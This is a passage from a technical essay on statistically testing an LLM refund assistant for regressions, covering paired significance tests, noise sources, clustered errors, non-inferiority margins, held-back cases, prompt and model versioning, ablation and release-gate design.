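Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, prefer a one-sided test, which counts only results in the direction of a decline. For the shop this halves the *p*-value to 0.048, just under the usual 5% threshold. The choice is legitimate if the engineers make it before the run, but a verdict that depends on it is fragile, because with 12 broken cases instead of 13 the one-sided *p*-value would be 0.072.

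The result is inconclusive because the 95% interval for the change runs from −8.1 to +0.1 points. The new prompt may have done no harm, or it may have raised the failure rate from 10% to 18%. The test was also too small. If the true drop is four points, a two-sided test on a single run of 200 cases would find a significant difference slightly less than half the time.

### How much pairing and averaging help

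In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured prediction noise and data noise across more than 100,000 pairs of models. Separating the two requires several answers to each question. Prediction noise is the variation among a model's answers to the same question. Data noise is how much the gap between two models' average scores varies from question to question, after correcting for the prediction noise that remains in those averages. For MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, Wang had about 1,000 answers per question.

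In a paired comparison, the data noise depends only on how much the gap between the two models varies from question to question. This variation is small if the same questions are hard for both models. Pairing does not reduce prediction noise, because each model's random variation is independent of the other's. Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, the data part of the standard error was typically less than half the prediction part.

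Averaging over many answers can therefore help a great deal. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for *p* < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
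| Paired and averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing or averaging alone lowers the threshold from 11 points to 8. Using both lowers it to between 2 and 4, because each removes noise that the other leaves. The gain could be larger for the shop, since two prompts on the same model should behave more alike than two different models.

The balance between prediction noise and data noise depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. This supports the warning in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores. Suppose a model's chances of answering a set of true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, each chance becomes either 0 or 1, which triples the variance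 that repeating the questions cannot remove, from 1/12 to 1/4.

Teams that have only the overall scores can use Wang's rule of thumb that the paired standard error is roughly √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), the standard error of one model's score. For the shop this gives 2.1 points, the same as the full calculation. Wang's data come only from tests with right and wrong answers, and the rule can fail when models score close to random guessing.

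### Comparing a version with itself

The shop can measure its prediction noise by running the old version twice. The true difference is zero, so every changed verdict is due to chance. If 12 of the 200 cases change, and the new version is as variable as the old one, the prediction variance in a comparison is about 12/200, or 0.06. The total variance in the comparison between versions was about 0.09, which leaves about 0.03 for data noise. The engineers should repeat the self-comparison several times, because a single one could easily have produced 8 changes or 16.

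Kübler and colleagues ran the same command twice on more than 25,000 questions with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Between runs, 1.3% of the answers switched between correct and incorrect, but the score moved by only 0.02 points. Compressing the model switched 8.7% of the answers, again with no detectable decline in the score, because the numbers of newly correct and newly incorrect answers were nearly equal. The number of changed answers alone therefore doesn't show whether a model has regressed.

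Comparing a version with itself also tests the formulas' assumption that chance affects each case separately. A slow endpoint can make many cases fail together. A paired test on two runs can't distinguish this from a worse prompt, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a small *p*-value doesn't fix a comparison of single scores. If 12 verdicts typically change between runs of the same version, the two scores should usually differ by less than about 3.5 points. If they often differ by more, something is affecting whole runs. The engineers can alternate trials of the old and new versions so that such disturbances affect both.

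Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, compared an unmodified model with itself as part of a study of faster or compressed models. An LLM judge rated two samples from the unmodified model on each of 220 prompts. The average difference was −0.05 on a seven-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to +0.08. Kaplan also tested a speed-up method that, in theory, leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged. During development, this test exposed two software defects that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality.

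### More trials or more cases

With an estimate of both kinds of noise, the engineers can work out how small a drop they are likely to detect. Miller's formula for the smallest detectable difference is

*δ* = (*z*_α/2 + *z*_β) × √[(*ω*² + *σ*²_A/*K* + *σ*²_B/*K*)/*N*]

Here *ω*² is the paired data variance, and *σ*²_A and *σ*²_B are the two versions' prediction variances. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the first bracket is 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.8. The shop's estimates (*ω*² = 0.03 and *σ*²_A + *σ*²_B = 0.06) give the following:

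| Cases | Trials per case | Trials per version | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 5.9 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 4.1 points |
| 200 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 3.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 2.7 points |

New cases help more than the same number of repeat trials, but someone has to write the cases. The shop's practical next step is to run all 200 cases five times with each version. If the gap were still four points, *z* would be about 2.8. The engineers should set the number of trials in advance, because adding trials until the result is significant causes extra false alarms. Rerunning only the 13 broken cases with the new prompt would also mislead them, since cases that failed by bad luck will tend to pass next time.

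Detecting small differences requires large test sets. With the variances and correlation stated in Miller's example, detecting a three-point difference takes about 730 questions, although Miller gives the number as 969. Even 730 is far more than most small teams have.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping questions whose verdicts rarely change. They ran a model ten times on a set of 12,032 questions and found that the verdicts on nearly half of them never changed. The remaining questions still accounted for 86% of the changes caused by heavy compression. Dropping the stable questions makes sense when testing compression, which disturbs the whole model slightly. It is riskier when testing prompt edits, because a careless edit can break a case that has always passed, the kind of failure a regression suite exists to catch.

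### Related cases and small samples

The formulas so far assume that cases are independent. Suppose the shop's 200 cases are really 40 situations, each in five wordings. If the new prompt mishandles late returns, all five wordings of that situation may break together, which is closer to one piece of evidence than five. A clustered standard error allows for this by adding up the deviations within each group *c* before squaring them:

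SE = (1/*N*) × √[Σ_c (Σ_i (*d*ᵢ − *d̄*))²]

Miller calculated clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on two reading tests with several questions per passage. The clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP and 10% larger on RACE-H.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, shows the effect with maths problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of scores was 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points for ten problems from each of ten templates. A standard planning formula multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) when cases come in groups of *m*, where *ρ* is the correlation between cases in the same group. If *ρ* were 0.5 for the changes in the shop's verdicts, the factor would be 1.7, and the paired *z*-score would fall from 1.9 to 1.1. A shared source isn't always a problem, though. Qiu found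 a typical *ρ* of only 0.034 for coding tasks from the same software project.

Clustered errors are unreliable when there are few groups. With ten templates, 95% intervals based on resampling whole templates contained the true score only 85% of the time. Qiu got better results by estimating *ρ* from earlier evaluations, which a team with stored results can also do.

Repeated trials of one case are related too, so the shop must average them before it calculates a standard error. Five trials of each of 200 cases give it 200 averages, not 1,000 independent results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) likewise treats six paraphrases of a question as one unit.

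Small test sets also make the usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, less reliable, because it depends on a normal approximation. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that these intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When an assistant passes 20 cases out of 20, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if there were no uncertainty. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from 84% to 100% for the same result.

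In a comparison of two versions, the number of changed cases matters more than the size of the suite. If only four of the 200 verdicts change and all four are breaks, the sign test gives a two-sided *p*-value of 0.125. Even if all the changes are in the same direction, it takes at least six to get below 0.05. The engineers should still read the four transcripts, because one may reveal a clearly wrong instruction in the new prompt.

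### Testing many measures at once

The shop may also track politeness, reply length, identity checks and results for each type of refund. If it tests 20 independent measures at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025 here. Holm's method compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its threshold. It gives the same protection against false alarms and misses fewer real differences. Comparing several versions creates the same problem. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six models, which makes 15 pairs.

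Both corrections make a real regression in one measure harder to detect. Kübler and colleagues instead combine results from several benchmarks in different ways. Pooling all the questions works best when a decline affects every benchmark, while a test based on the largest standardised drop works best when only one is affected. For a compressed model that lost 0.11 points overall, the pooled test gave a *p*-value of 0.21, but the largest-drop test gave 0.014. Their rule flags a model if any of three tests gives a *p*-value below 0.05, so the false-alarm rate could reach 15%.

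A simpler option for the shop would be to choose one main measure before the run, such as the share of cases that pass every grader. If any other measure dropped surprisingly, the shop would run fresh trials on it before treating the drop as a finding.

### No difference found, or no worse

A nonsignificant result doesn't show that a new version is safe, because a test can miss a real decline simply by being too small. To show that the new version is no worse, the shop needs a non-inferiority test. Before the run, it sets a margin, the largest drop it would accept. The new version passes if the whole 95% interval for the change lies above that limit. These invented results use a margin of two points:

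| Cases | Broke | Fixed | 95% interval for the change, in points | Shown to be worse? | Shown to be within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 13 | 5 | −8.1 to +0.1 | No | No |
| 200 | 9 | 9 | −4.2 to +4.2 | No | No |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20 | −1.2 to +1.2 | No | Yes |
| 5,000 | 130 | 80 | −1.6 to −0.4 | Yes | Yes |

In the second row the two scores are identical, yet the new version could still be four points worse. In the last row the new version is almost certainly worse, but by an amount the shop has said it can accept. Wang gives the related example of two models with true success rates of 60% and 61%. With enough trials, any such difference becomes statistically significant, so a team needs a separate standard for how large a difference matters.

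The margin should reflect what the product requires. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests basing it on something like a service agreement rather than picking a round number. It should also be set before seeing the data, because otherwise a team could always choose one wide enough to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* derives its bounds from the data rather than from a margin set in advance, so it treats them as ruling out larger effects, not as proof of equivalence.

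Narrow margins require many cases. With the shop's noise estimates, an equally good new version would need about 1,800 cases, with one trial each, for an 80% chance of passing a two-point margin. *Stateful CARS* (2026) tried to show that a safeguard for agents did not reduce their success on τ-bench by more than ten points. It used six variants of the test on the same 15 tasks. The average difference was zero, but four variants failed because their intervals were wider than the margin. The paper left the question open and estimated that settling it would take 10 to 100 times as many tasks.

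### When only these 200 cases matter

Data noise is irrelevant if the shop wrote these cases itself and wants to know only whether they still pass. Wang acknowledges this, giving the example of a driving test whose questions are public. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

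The refund comparison may be an example. With prediction noise alone, the standard error is √(0.06/200), or 1.7 points, so *z* rises from 1.9 to 2.3 and the *p*-value is about 0.02. The engineers would have fairly good evidence that the new prompt does worse on these 200 cases, but weaker evidence that it does worse on refunds in general.

The run counts that Bjarnason and colleagues recommend for coding agents also apply to a fixed set of tasks. With the typical variation they measured, detecting a one-point improvement takes 36 runs of each agent. More runs would make the estimate for those tasks more precise, but data noise would still limit any claim about other software problems.

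The shop cares about a few cases in themselves, such as one that checks whether the assistant verifies a customer's identity. For most of the suite, it cares about how the assistant will handle future customers' requests, so data noise belongs in the calculation. The formula assumes that the cases are a random sample of customer requests. If the engineers collected them from past complaints, the suite contains too many difficult requests, and the standard error doesn't correct for that.

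### One success or all successes

Pass^k, the measure from τ-bench, shows how consistently the assistant handles a case, because all *k* trials have to succeed. Anthropic contrasts it with pass@k, the probability of at least one success in *k* trials. If each trial has a 75% chance of success, three trials give

pass@3 = 1 − 0.25³ = 98%

pass^3 = 0.75³ = 42%

Pass@k suits a coding tool that can try several solutions and keep one that works, but the refund assistant should be measured with pass^k. The 42% applies only if every case has the same 75% chance of passing, so the harness calculates pass^k for each case and then averages the results.

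A change can make an assistant less consistent without lowering its average pass rate. Suppose the old version always passes 180 of the 200 cases and always fails the other 20, while the new version has a 90% chance of passing each case. Both average 90%, so comparing averages would not reveal the change. But pass^3, the chance of passing a case on all three tries, falls from 90% to 73%, while pass@3, the chance of passing at least once in three tries, rises from 90% to 99.9%. Customers whose requests used to work every time would now get a wrong answer about one time in ten, while those with the 20 difficult requests would usually get a right one.

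Estimating these measures takes at least *k* trials per case, and their error bars need more care. Qiu's method of widening intervals when cases are related worked well for single-trial scores, but for pass@16 on problems from ten templates, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 76% of the time.

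## Building a regression suite: test cases, versioned prompts and release gates

The shop can use a significance test to detect a change in a score, but not to judge whether its 200 cases were the right ones to run. The engineers have to judge that when they choose the cases, and again as the product, the policy and the model change.

### Where the cases come from

Anthropic suggests taking the first 20 to 50 cases from the checks engineers already make by hand before a release, then from bug reports and support tickets, starting with the failures that hurt the most users. The shop's first case could be the customer who wanted a gift-card purchase refunded to a Mastercard. The second could be a customer who asked to return one item and got a refund for the whole order.

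Mullen and Gunderman build each test around a single mistake and check one visible action. For example, when a user asks about the weather, one test checks that the agent ran a web search instead of answering from memory. When such a test fails, the engineers know where to look, unlike when a score on long tasks drops by five points. They reserve strict checks for simple tasks with one good solution. For harder tasks they grade the outcome, because an agent may find a correct route that nobody expected. The shop can require the assistant to identify the customer before filing a return, but it shouldn't prescribe the order of every lookup.

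A suite also needs cases where a behaviour should *not* occur. Anthropic learned this when it tested web search in its Claude app. Tests that only checked whether the model searched when it should would have favoured a model that searched for almost everything, so the team added questions such as who founded Apple, which the model should answer from memory. The shop has the same problem with refusals:

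| Behaviour | Should occur | Should not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a refund to a card | The customer paid with a gift card and asks for the money on a Mastercard | The customer paid with that Mastercard |
| Ask for confirmation | The customer asks to return a tablet | The customer has just confirmed the same return |
| Hand over to a human | The customer reports a charge they don't recognise | The customer asks when the return period ends |

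Anthropic considers a test case clear if two experts would independently reach the same verdict. It also recommends writing a reference solution, a known correct result that passes every grader. For the tablet case, this is a suitable reply and a script that files the gift-card return. The shop should also add a known wrong result, such as a refund to the Mastercard, and confirm that the graders fail it.

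These checks catch faults that are easy to miss when reading a case. Some tasks from the evaluation organisation METR told agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them. When a strong model fails a case in all of many trials, Anthropic first suspects that the case is faulty.

Each trial must start from a clean environment, and for refunds that includes a fixed date. An order delivered on 1 March is within a 30-day return period when an engineer writes the case that month, but outside it by April. Unless the harness sets the clock as well as the database, the case will start to fail even if the system being tested hasn't changed.

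Suites grow quickly once a team starts collecting failures. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, Maiorano (2026) describes testing an unreleased marketing assistant for four weeks, during which the main suite grew from 59 cases to 133. New cases came from employees' own sessions, failures that earlier tests had caught, and attempts to break the assistant. Maiorano sorted them into four groups (everyday requests, complex multi-step requests, requests that invite made-up answers, and attacks) so that easy everyday requests would not dominate the suite.

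### Held-back cases

Engineers who edit a prompt until every test case passes may produce a prompt that works for little else. An extreme example is adding the line "refund tablets to the gift card" to the prompt. Automation makes this kind of overfitting easier. Mullen and Gunderman suggest a loop in which a model rewrites its own system prompt until a failing test passes, with the other tests used to detect regressions.

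Picking the highest-scoring prompt from many can by itself produce a false improvement. Suppose an engineer tries 20 rewordings of a prompt on 50 cases, and all 20 are equally good, with a 90% chance of passing each case. The highest of the 20 scores will average 97%, by luck.

The shop can detect this by holding back some cases from the people and programs that edit the prompt. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) reserved half of each task's 200 examples for the final test. The shop might keep 150 cases open and hold back 50. If a new prompt raises the open score from 90% to 97% while the held-back score stays at 90%, most of the gain probably came from fitting the prompt to the test.

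Fifty cases give only a rough check, since a 90% score on them has a standard error of about four percentage points. Once an engineer changes the prompt in response to a held-back failure, that case should move to the open set, and the shop needs a replacement. All wordings of the same situation should go on the same side of the split, because otherwise the people editing the prompt have effectively seen the held-back case.

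### What to record with each score

In June, someone may want to know why the March score was higher. *Git*, the version-control system most programmers use, can show how the prompt's text changed, but the score also depended on the model, its settings, the tools and the test itself. The shop therefore needs to save the versions of all these parts together. An invented record of one run could look like this:

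| Item | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Run | 2026-11-18-02, started by the engineer who edited the prompt |
| Reason for the change | Customers didn't understand why a gift-card refund couldn't go to a card |
| System prompt | Version 41, with the exact text and its difference from version 40 |
| Model | The provider's dated identifier, not its general name |
| Model settings | Temperature 1.0, medium reasoning effort, at most 2,000 tokens per reply |
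| Tools | Tool code and descriptions, version 17 |
| Retrieval data | Copy of the returns-policy articles from 1 November |
| Test set | Version 3.2.0, 200 cases, simulated clock set to 10 March 2026 |
| Graders | Database checks, version 12; judge model, its prompt and rubric, version 5 |
| Harness | Version 2.8, two-minute limit, simulated customer's model and prompt |
| Trials | 600 (three per case); 579 passed and 21 failed, including 2 that ran out of time |
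| Reruns | 3, because the test database was down |
| Scoring rule | A trial passes if every grader passes it; the score is the share of trials passed, 96.5% |
| Stored evidence | All transcripts and final database states |

Retrieval data are documents that the software looks up and adds to the model's input. Teams can easily forget to save them because they often belong to another department. If support staff rewrite an article on gift cards, the assistant's answers can change even though the prompt, model and code stay the same.

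The record should name a pinned version of the model. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) treats the use of a general name as a "code smell", a pattern that suggests trouble in a program. Its example replaces "gpt-4o" with "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". The model behind a general name can change, and so can its hidden prompts and safety filters.

The last four rows follow the "rollout card" proposed by Masters and colleagues, which keeps the full evidence of a run together with the rule used to score it. The card also includes a "drops manifest", a list of what the score leaves out, so that later readers can tell whether they can answer a new question from the stored evidence.

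Programmers need the row that gives the reason for a change. *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025) lists the questions that developers ask about their prompts, including why someone made a change, whether it improved the behaviour as intended, and whether it unexpectedly made anything worse.

### How prompts change in practice

Public projects seldom keep such records. In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) searched the histories of 243 public Python projects up to August 2024 and found 1,262 changed prompts. Additions made up 30% of the edits and removals only 9%, so prompts tended to grow. Most edits to a prompt's components changed specific instructions and constraints rather than the basic task.

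Only 204 of the 931 commit messages (programmers' notes on their changes) mentioned the prompt, and 142 of those were as vague as "Update prompts". A language model flagged 205 edits that might have made a prompt contradict itself, and the researchers confirmed 15 of them by hand. One prompt asked for code in chunks of 150 lines and later asked for the next 400 lines. Fifteen is a small share of the 1,262 edits, though the model may have missed other contradictions.

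The researchers also tried to check whether edits had the intended effect, but found usable test cases or example inputs in only seven of the 101 projects with documented prompt changes. The output changed as intended in four of these, didn't change in two, and changed in a way the developers had not asked for in one. Seven projects are too few to show how often edits fail. The researchers' inability to test the other 94 is the more useful result, because the developers presumably had no easy way to test them either.

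Newer evidence shows that even a leading laboratory makes large edits to its prompts. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) compared 12 dated system prompts that Anthropic published for its Claude Sonnet models. Between consecutive versions, Anthropic added or removed 1,319 words on average, but the net change in length averaged only 362. A team that tracked only the length of its prompt would therefore miss most of the editing. A chain of leaked Claude prompts appeared to change more than ten times as much, but the paper attributes this to the unreliable record of leaks, not to real changes in the product. It also warns about details in a prompt that go out of date, which at the shop might be a holiday return deadline or the name of a discontinued product.

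### When the model changes and the prompt doesn't

A prompt can start to perform worse when the model is updated, even if nobody edits the prompt. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2024), an early study of this problem, tested four prompts for labelling online comments as toxic or non-toxic on five GPT-3.5 models that OpenAI released between March 2022 and September 2023. The researchers used 1,000 comments from news sites and 174 discussions among programmers on GitHub, and treated each of the ten pairs of models as a possible update.

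That gave 80 combinations of update, prompt and dataset. Accuracy fell in 47 of them (58.8%), and by more than five percentage points in 33 of those. One update, from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003, raised average accuracy on the news comments by 11.8 points but lowered it on the GitHub discussions by 16.8.

Updates also changed which prompt was best. On the news comments, a prompt with a detailed definition of toxicity scored highest on the first four models. On the fifth, it scored 8.7 points lower than a prompt with two worked examples. Even when an update improved overall accuracy, it nearly always made at least one correct answer wrong. Across all updates, 10.9% of answers went from right to wrong. On GitHub, 90% of these new errors were on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the data.

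The accuracy figures for the news comments can mislead because only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic. A program that always answered "non-toxic" would have scored 95.9%, better than any of the 20 combinations of model and prompt. Ma and colleagues report similar results with F1, a measure on which such a program would score poorly, so the unbalanced data alone doesn't explain the regressions. But the study covers only one task and one family of models, all of them now old.

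From these results, Ma and colleagues proposed changing regression testing in three ways:

1. Test slices, which are groups of related cases, and raise an alarm when a slice's score drops by more than a set amount. Single answers flip too often to serve as tests, and an overall score can hide a damaged group.
2. Track the versions of the prompt and the model together, since the best prompt for one model may not be the best for the next. The right response to an update may be to bring back an older prompt.
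3. Allow for random variation in the output, with suitable statistical tests and smaller test sets that keep repeated runs affordable.

Later research confirms the basic problem on newer models. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) asked successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama to grade how well a passage answered a search query, using fixed prompts. Between versions 3.1 and 3.5 of Gemini Flash Lite, exact agreement with human grades on one set of queries rose from 46.8% to 54.1%, but the newer version got 5.7% of the items wrong that the older one had graded correctly. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini lowered agreement from 55.8% to 35.6% with a simple prompt, but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% with a prompt based on a list of questions. Three repeated runs of the Gemini Flash models gave almost identical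 scores, so random variation is an unlikely explanation.

Part of the explanation, according to Yang and colleagues, is that prompts leave a lot unsaid. For each of three tasks, they collected 20 plausible requirements, such as reminding a traveller about visas, and wrote prompts that each included only half of them. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. But when a newer model replaced an older one, compliance dropped by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. The shop's assistant may always mention how long a refund takes, although no instruction asks for it, and then stop after an update. A suite drawn only from the prompt's text would miss the change, so the engineers need cases for the behaviour that customers rely on, whether or not the prompt asks for it.

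Rerunning only the cases that an update is likely to break would save money. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested whether signals available when the old model runs could identify those cases in advance, and found none that worked universally. Until someone finds a better predictor, teams need to rerun the whole suite for each new model, which will happen often. *Prompt Migration* (2025), which includes regression tests of an enterprise search product on different models, counts 15 to 18 major model releases in 2024, compared with two or three in 2020.

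### Testing a prompt line by line

After a year of additions, nobody may know which lines of the shop's prompt still matter. The engineers can find out by ablation. They remove one line, run the suite with several trials per case and compare the result with that of the full prompt, then put the line back and repeat with the next. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes using this method in April 2026, when a broader set of tests revealed a 3% drop that the company's usual tests had missed. Anthropic has since committed to testing every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model it affects, and to continuing the ablations.

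Testing 30 lines on 200 cases, with five trials per case, would take the shop 30,000 trials, plus 1,000 for the full prompt. Bhardwaj (2026) paid $227 for 7,605 agent trials in *AgentAssay*, or about three cents each. At that price, the ablation would cost about $930. The engineers can often spend less by removing related lines together and testing them separately only if the score changes. They also need to correct for making 30 comparisons, or harmless deletions will set off false alarms.

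Lines in a prompt can also interact. Suppose one line tells the assistant to list the details of a return and get an explicit yes, and another tells it never to change an order without permission. Removing either may have no effect because the other still prevents unwanted returns, but removing both would allow them. Lines can also do harm in combination. Anthropic found that its limit on the length of replies did damage when combined with other changes to the prompt.

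One reason to delete a prompt line that makes no difference is that shorter prompts can improve accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy could drop by 19% as they put more requirements into one prompt. Models also met 65.2% of the requirements taken from developers' existing prompts without being told to, so many lines probably have little effect on a given model.

But a line might seem useless for two other reasons. The suite may contain no case that needs it, which is especially likely for rules about rare situations, or the current model may behave well without it while the next one won't. The engineers can delete the line, but they should keep a case that tests the behaviour and rerun it whenever the model changes.

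### Designing a release gate

A release gate is a rule that decides from test results whether a change may reach users. In ordinary software, the rule is usually that every test must pass. Suppose the shop has 100 cases and the assistant passes each of them 99% of the time. The chance that all 100 pass is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so this rule would reject an unchanged assistant about 63% of the time. Engineers would soon start rerunning the suite until it passed, and the gate would then block very few changes.

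The shop can fix this by allowing a few failures, but the best way to do so depends on which kind of regression it is worried about. The table compares four rules for 100 cases in ten groups of ten. In one kind of regression, every case becomes slightly less reliable. In the other, the pass rate for a single group, such as gift-card refunds, falls to 80% while the rest stay at 99%. The calculation assumes that trials are independent.

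| Rule for passing | Rejects an unchanged assistant | Rejects one where every case falls to 95% | Rejects one where one group falls to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 cases pass | 63% | 99% | 96% |
| At least 97 of 100 cases pass | 2% | 74% | 33% |
| At least 9 of 10 cases pass in every group | 4% | 59% | 64% |
| Five trials per case; at least 47 of 50 trials pass in every group | 2% | 94% | 99% |

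The overall threshold nearly eliminates false alarms but misses two-thirds of failures confined to one group. Separate thresholds for each group, or slice, catch almost twice as many of these failures but fewer general declines. Only the last rule detects both kinds of failure well, but it costs five times as much to run.

Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a ten-point drop takes about 100 trials per scenario. Checking 50 scenarios once would therefore cost $25,000 to $75,000 for complex agents that cost $5 to $15 a run. A refund conversation should cost much closer to the three cents he paid in his own experiments, but stopping early can still save money.

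He does this with a sequential test devised by the statistician Abraham Wald. Suppose the shop wants to distinguish a 98% pass rate from 88%. It starts with a ratio of 1. Each pass multiplies the ratio by 0.88/0.98, or 0.90, and each failure multiplies it by 0.12/0.02, or 6. If the ratio reaches 18, the shop concludes that the assistant has got worse. If it falls to 0.105, the shop concludes that it hasn't. Between these limits the verdict is "inconclusive" and testing continues. Testing stops if the first 21 trials all pass or if two of the first eight fail. The limits allow for repeated looks at the data. In this example, the chance of a false alarm is about 5% and the chance of a miss is about 10%.

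Some failures shouldn't be averaged with the rest. If the assistant sends one customer's order details to another, a 99% pass rate on other cases doesn't make up for it. The shop can mark a few cases as ones that must never fail, and stop a release after a single failure until someone has read the transcript. These cases need graders in code wherever possible. With 20 such cases, an LLM judge that wrongly fails 2% of good transcripts would stop about a third of releases even if every transcript were good.

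Even so, the assistant can pass these cases and still have faults. A fault that appears in one conversation out of ten has a 59% chance of not appearing in five trials. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1%, the shop would need about 300 trials without a failure. Where a mistake would be serious enough to require a rate that low, it's better to make the tool block the action than to rely on the assistant's good record.

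The release gate for Maiorano's marketing assistant set minimum scores for task success (80%), keeping track of a conversation (90%), safety (95%) and citing evidence where needed (80%). It also required nearly all responses to arrive within 15 seconds. The gate passed versions that met every threshold, rejected those that fell below 70% of any target, and left the rest for a person to decide. The largest test suite took about 13 minutes, short enough to run after every merged change.

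The gate rejected two of 38 runs. Both had 100% task success but cited evidence in only half of the cases that needed it, so a gate based on task success alone would have passed them. This is good evidence for using separate measures but weaker evidence for the thresholds. The two rejected runs were the first two in the study, and Maiorano counted a failure as severe because it broke the gate's own rule. Task success never fell below 91.5%, so it could have dropped by more than ten points and still met an 80% threshold. Because 70% of the safety target is 66.5%, a version that failed 30% of the safety tests would have gone to review instead of being rejected.

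The shop would do better to set each threshold relative to the version now in use, and to test both versions in the same session. Its gate could work as follows:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Any failure in a case that must never fail | Stop until someone has read the transcript |
| A group falls below its threshold | Reject the change |
| Every group passes, and the overall drop is clearly within the accepted margin | Release to a small share of customers first |
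| The result is too uncertain to place | Run one more batch of a size fixed in advance, then let a named person decide |

The full gate is too slow to run after every small edit. Mullen and Gunderman advise against blocking a programmer's change because of one noisy run, and follow pass rates over many runs instead. The shop can run a quick set of code-graded cases after each edit and save the full gate for releases.

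### How a suite decays

Test cases can be defective even when experts wrote and checked them, as 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 were. According to Buchanan and colleagues, the instructions and the tests disagreed in 57% of the defective tasks, outside changes had broken 43%, and 29% had too little memory, time or other resources. Some tasks had more than one of these problems. In one database task, the tests required the agent to leave the database file byte-for-byte identical, but the instructions didn't mention this.

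Five tasks produced most of the score change in Terminal-Bench 2.1, the corrected version. Agents passed these tasks at most 15% of the time before the tests were repaired and more than half the time afterwards. Some other repairs lowered scores by closing loopholes. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that agents had solved every task in version 2.1 at least once, so none was still impossible.

Buchanan and colleagues used AI agents to look for defects in benchmark tasks. One agent collected evidence, a second proposed a diagnosis and a repair, and a third challenged the result and ran the known correct solution. People made the final decisions. Judged against the repairs that the maintainers accepted, the agents found 71% of the defective tasks, and 57% of their flags were right. These figures may overstate the agents' accuracy, because the agents had helped to choose the repairs. On 34 tasks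 from another benchmark, people confirmed 12 of the agents' 14 flags, but the agents missed a wrong reference answer, a question with two plausible answers, and bugs in shared grading code that affected 13 tasks. Shared graders should get extra checks because one mistake can affect many cases.

Terminal-Bench now revises its tasks continuously. Version 3.0 was a new set of 74 harder tasks, on which the best agent scored about 34%. Version 4.0 fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. Only two of the eight were removed because they were saturated, meaning that every current class of model solved them in five out of five attempts. Two others had public solutions, two made models refuse, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

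The shop should keep cases that the assistant always passes, which make up most of a regression suite. The rule on saturated tasks is meant for benchmarks that rank models, where a task that every model solves doesn't help distinguish them. The shop should retire a case when the policy behind it has changed or when it duplicates another. If the suite becomes too expensive, the engineers can run the cases with the most consistent results only before major releases.

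Much of the upkeep can be automated. The harness can run each case's reference solution every night, so that the engineers can repair broken cases before they affect a comparison. This check won't find cases that have become irrelevant, so someone also has to compare the suite with recent customer requests every few months. The support staff who know the policy are probably best placed to do this.

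### Keeping scores comparable

Every repair to the suite raises the question of what to do with old results. Terminal-Bench answers it with the version number:

| Part of the number that changes | Kind of change | Old results | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (3.2.0 to 4.0.0) | Cases, data, tools or resources | Run again | New cases on late returns |
| Second (3.2.0 to 3.3.0) | Graders | Regrade from stored evidence | The rubric accepts another correct reason |
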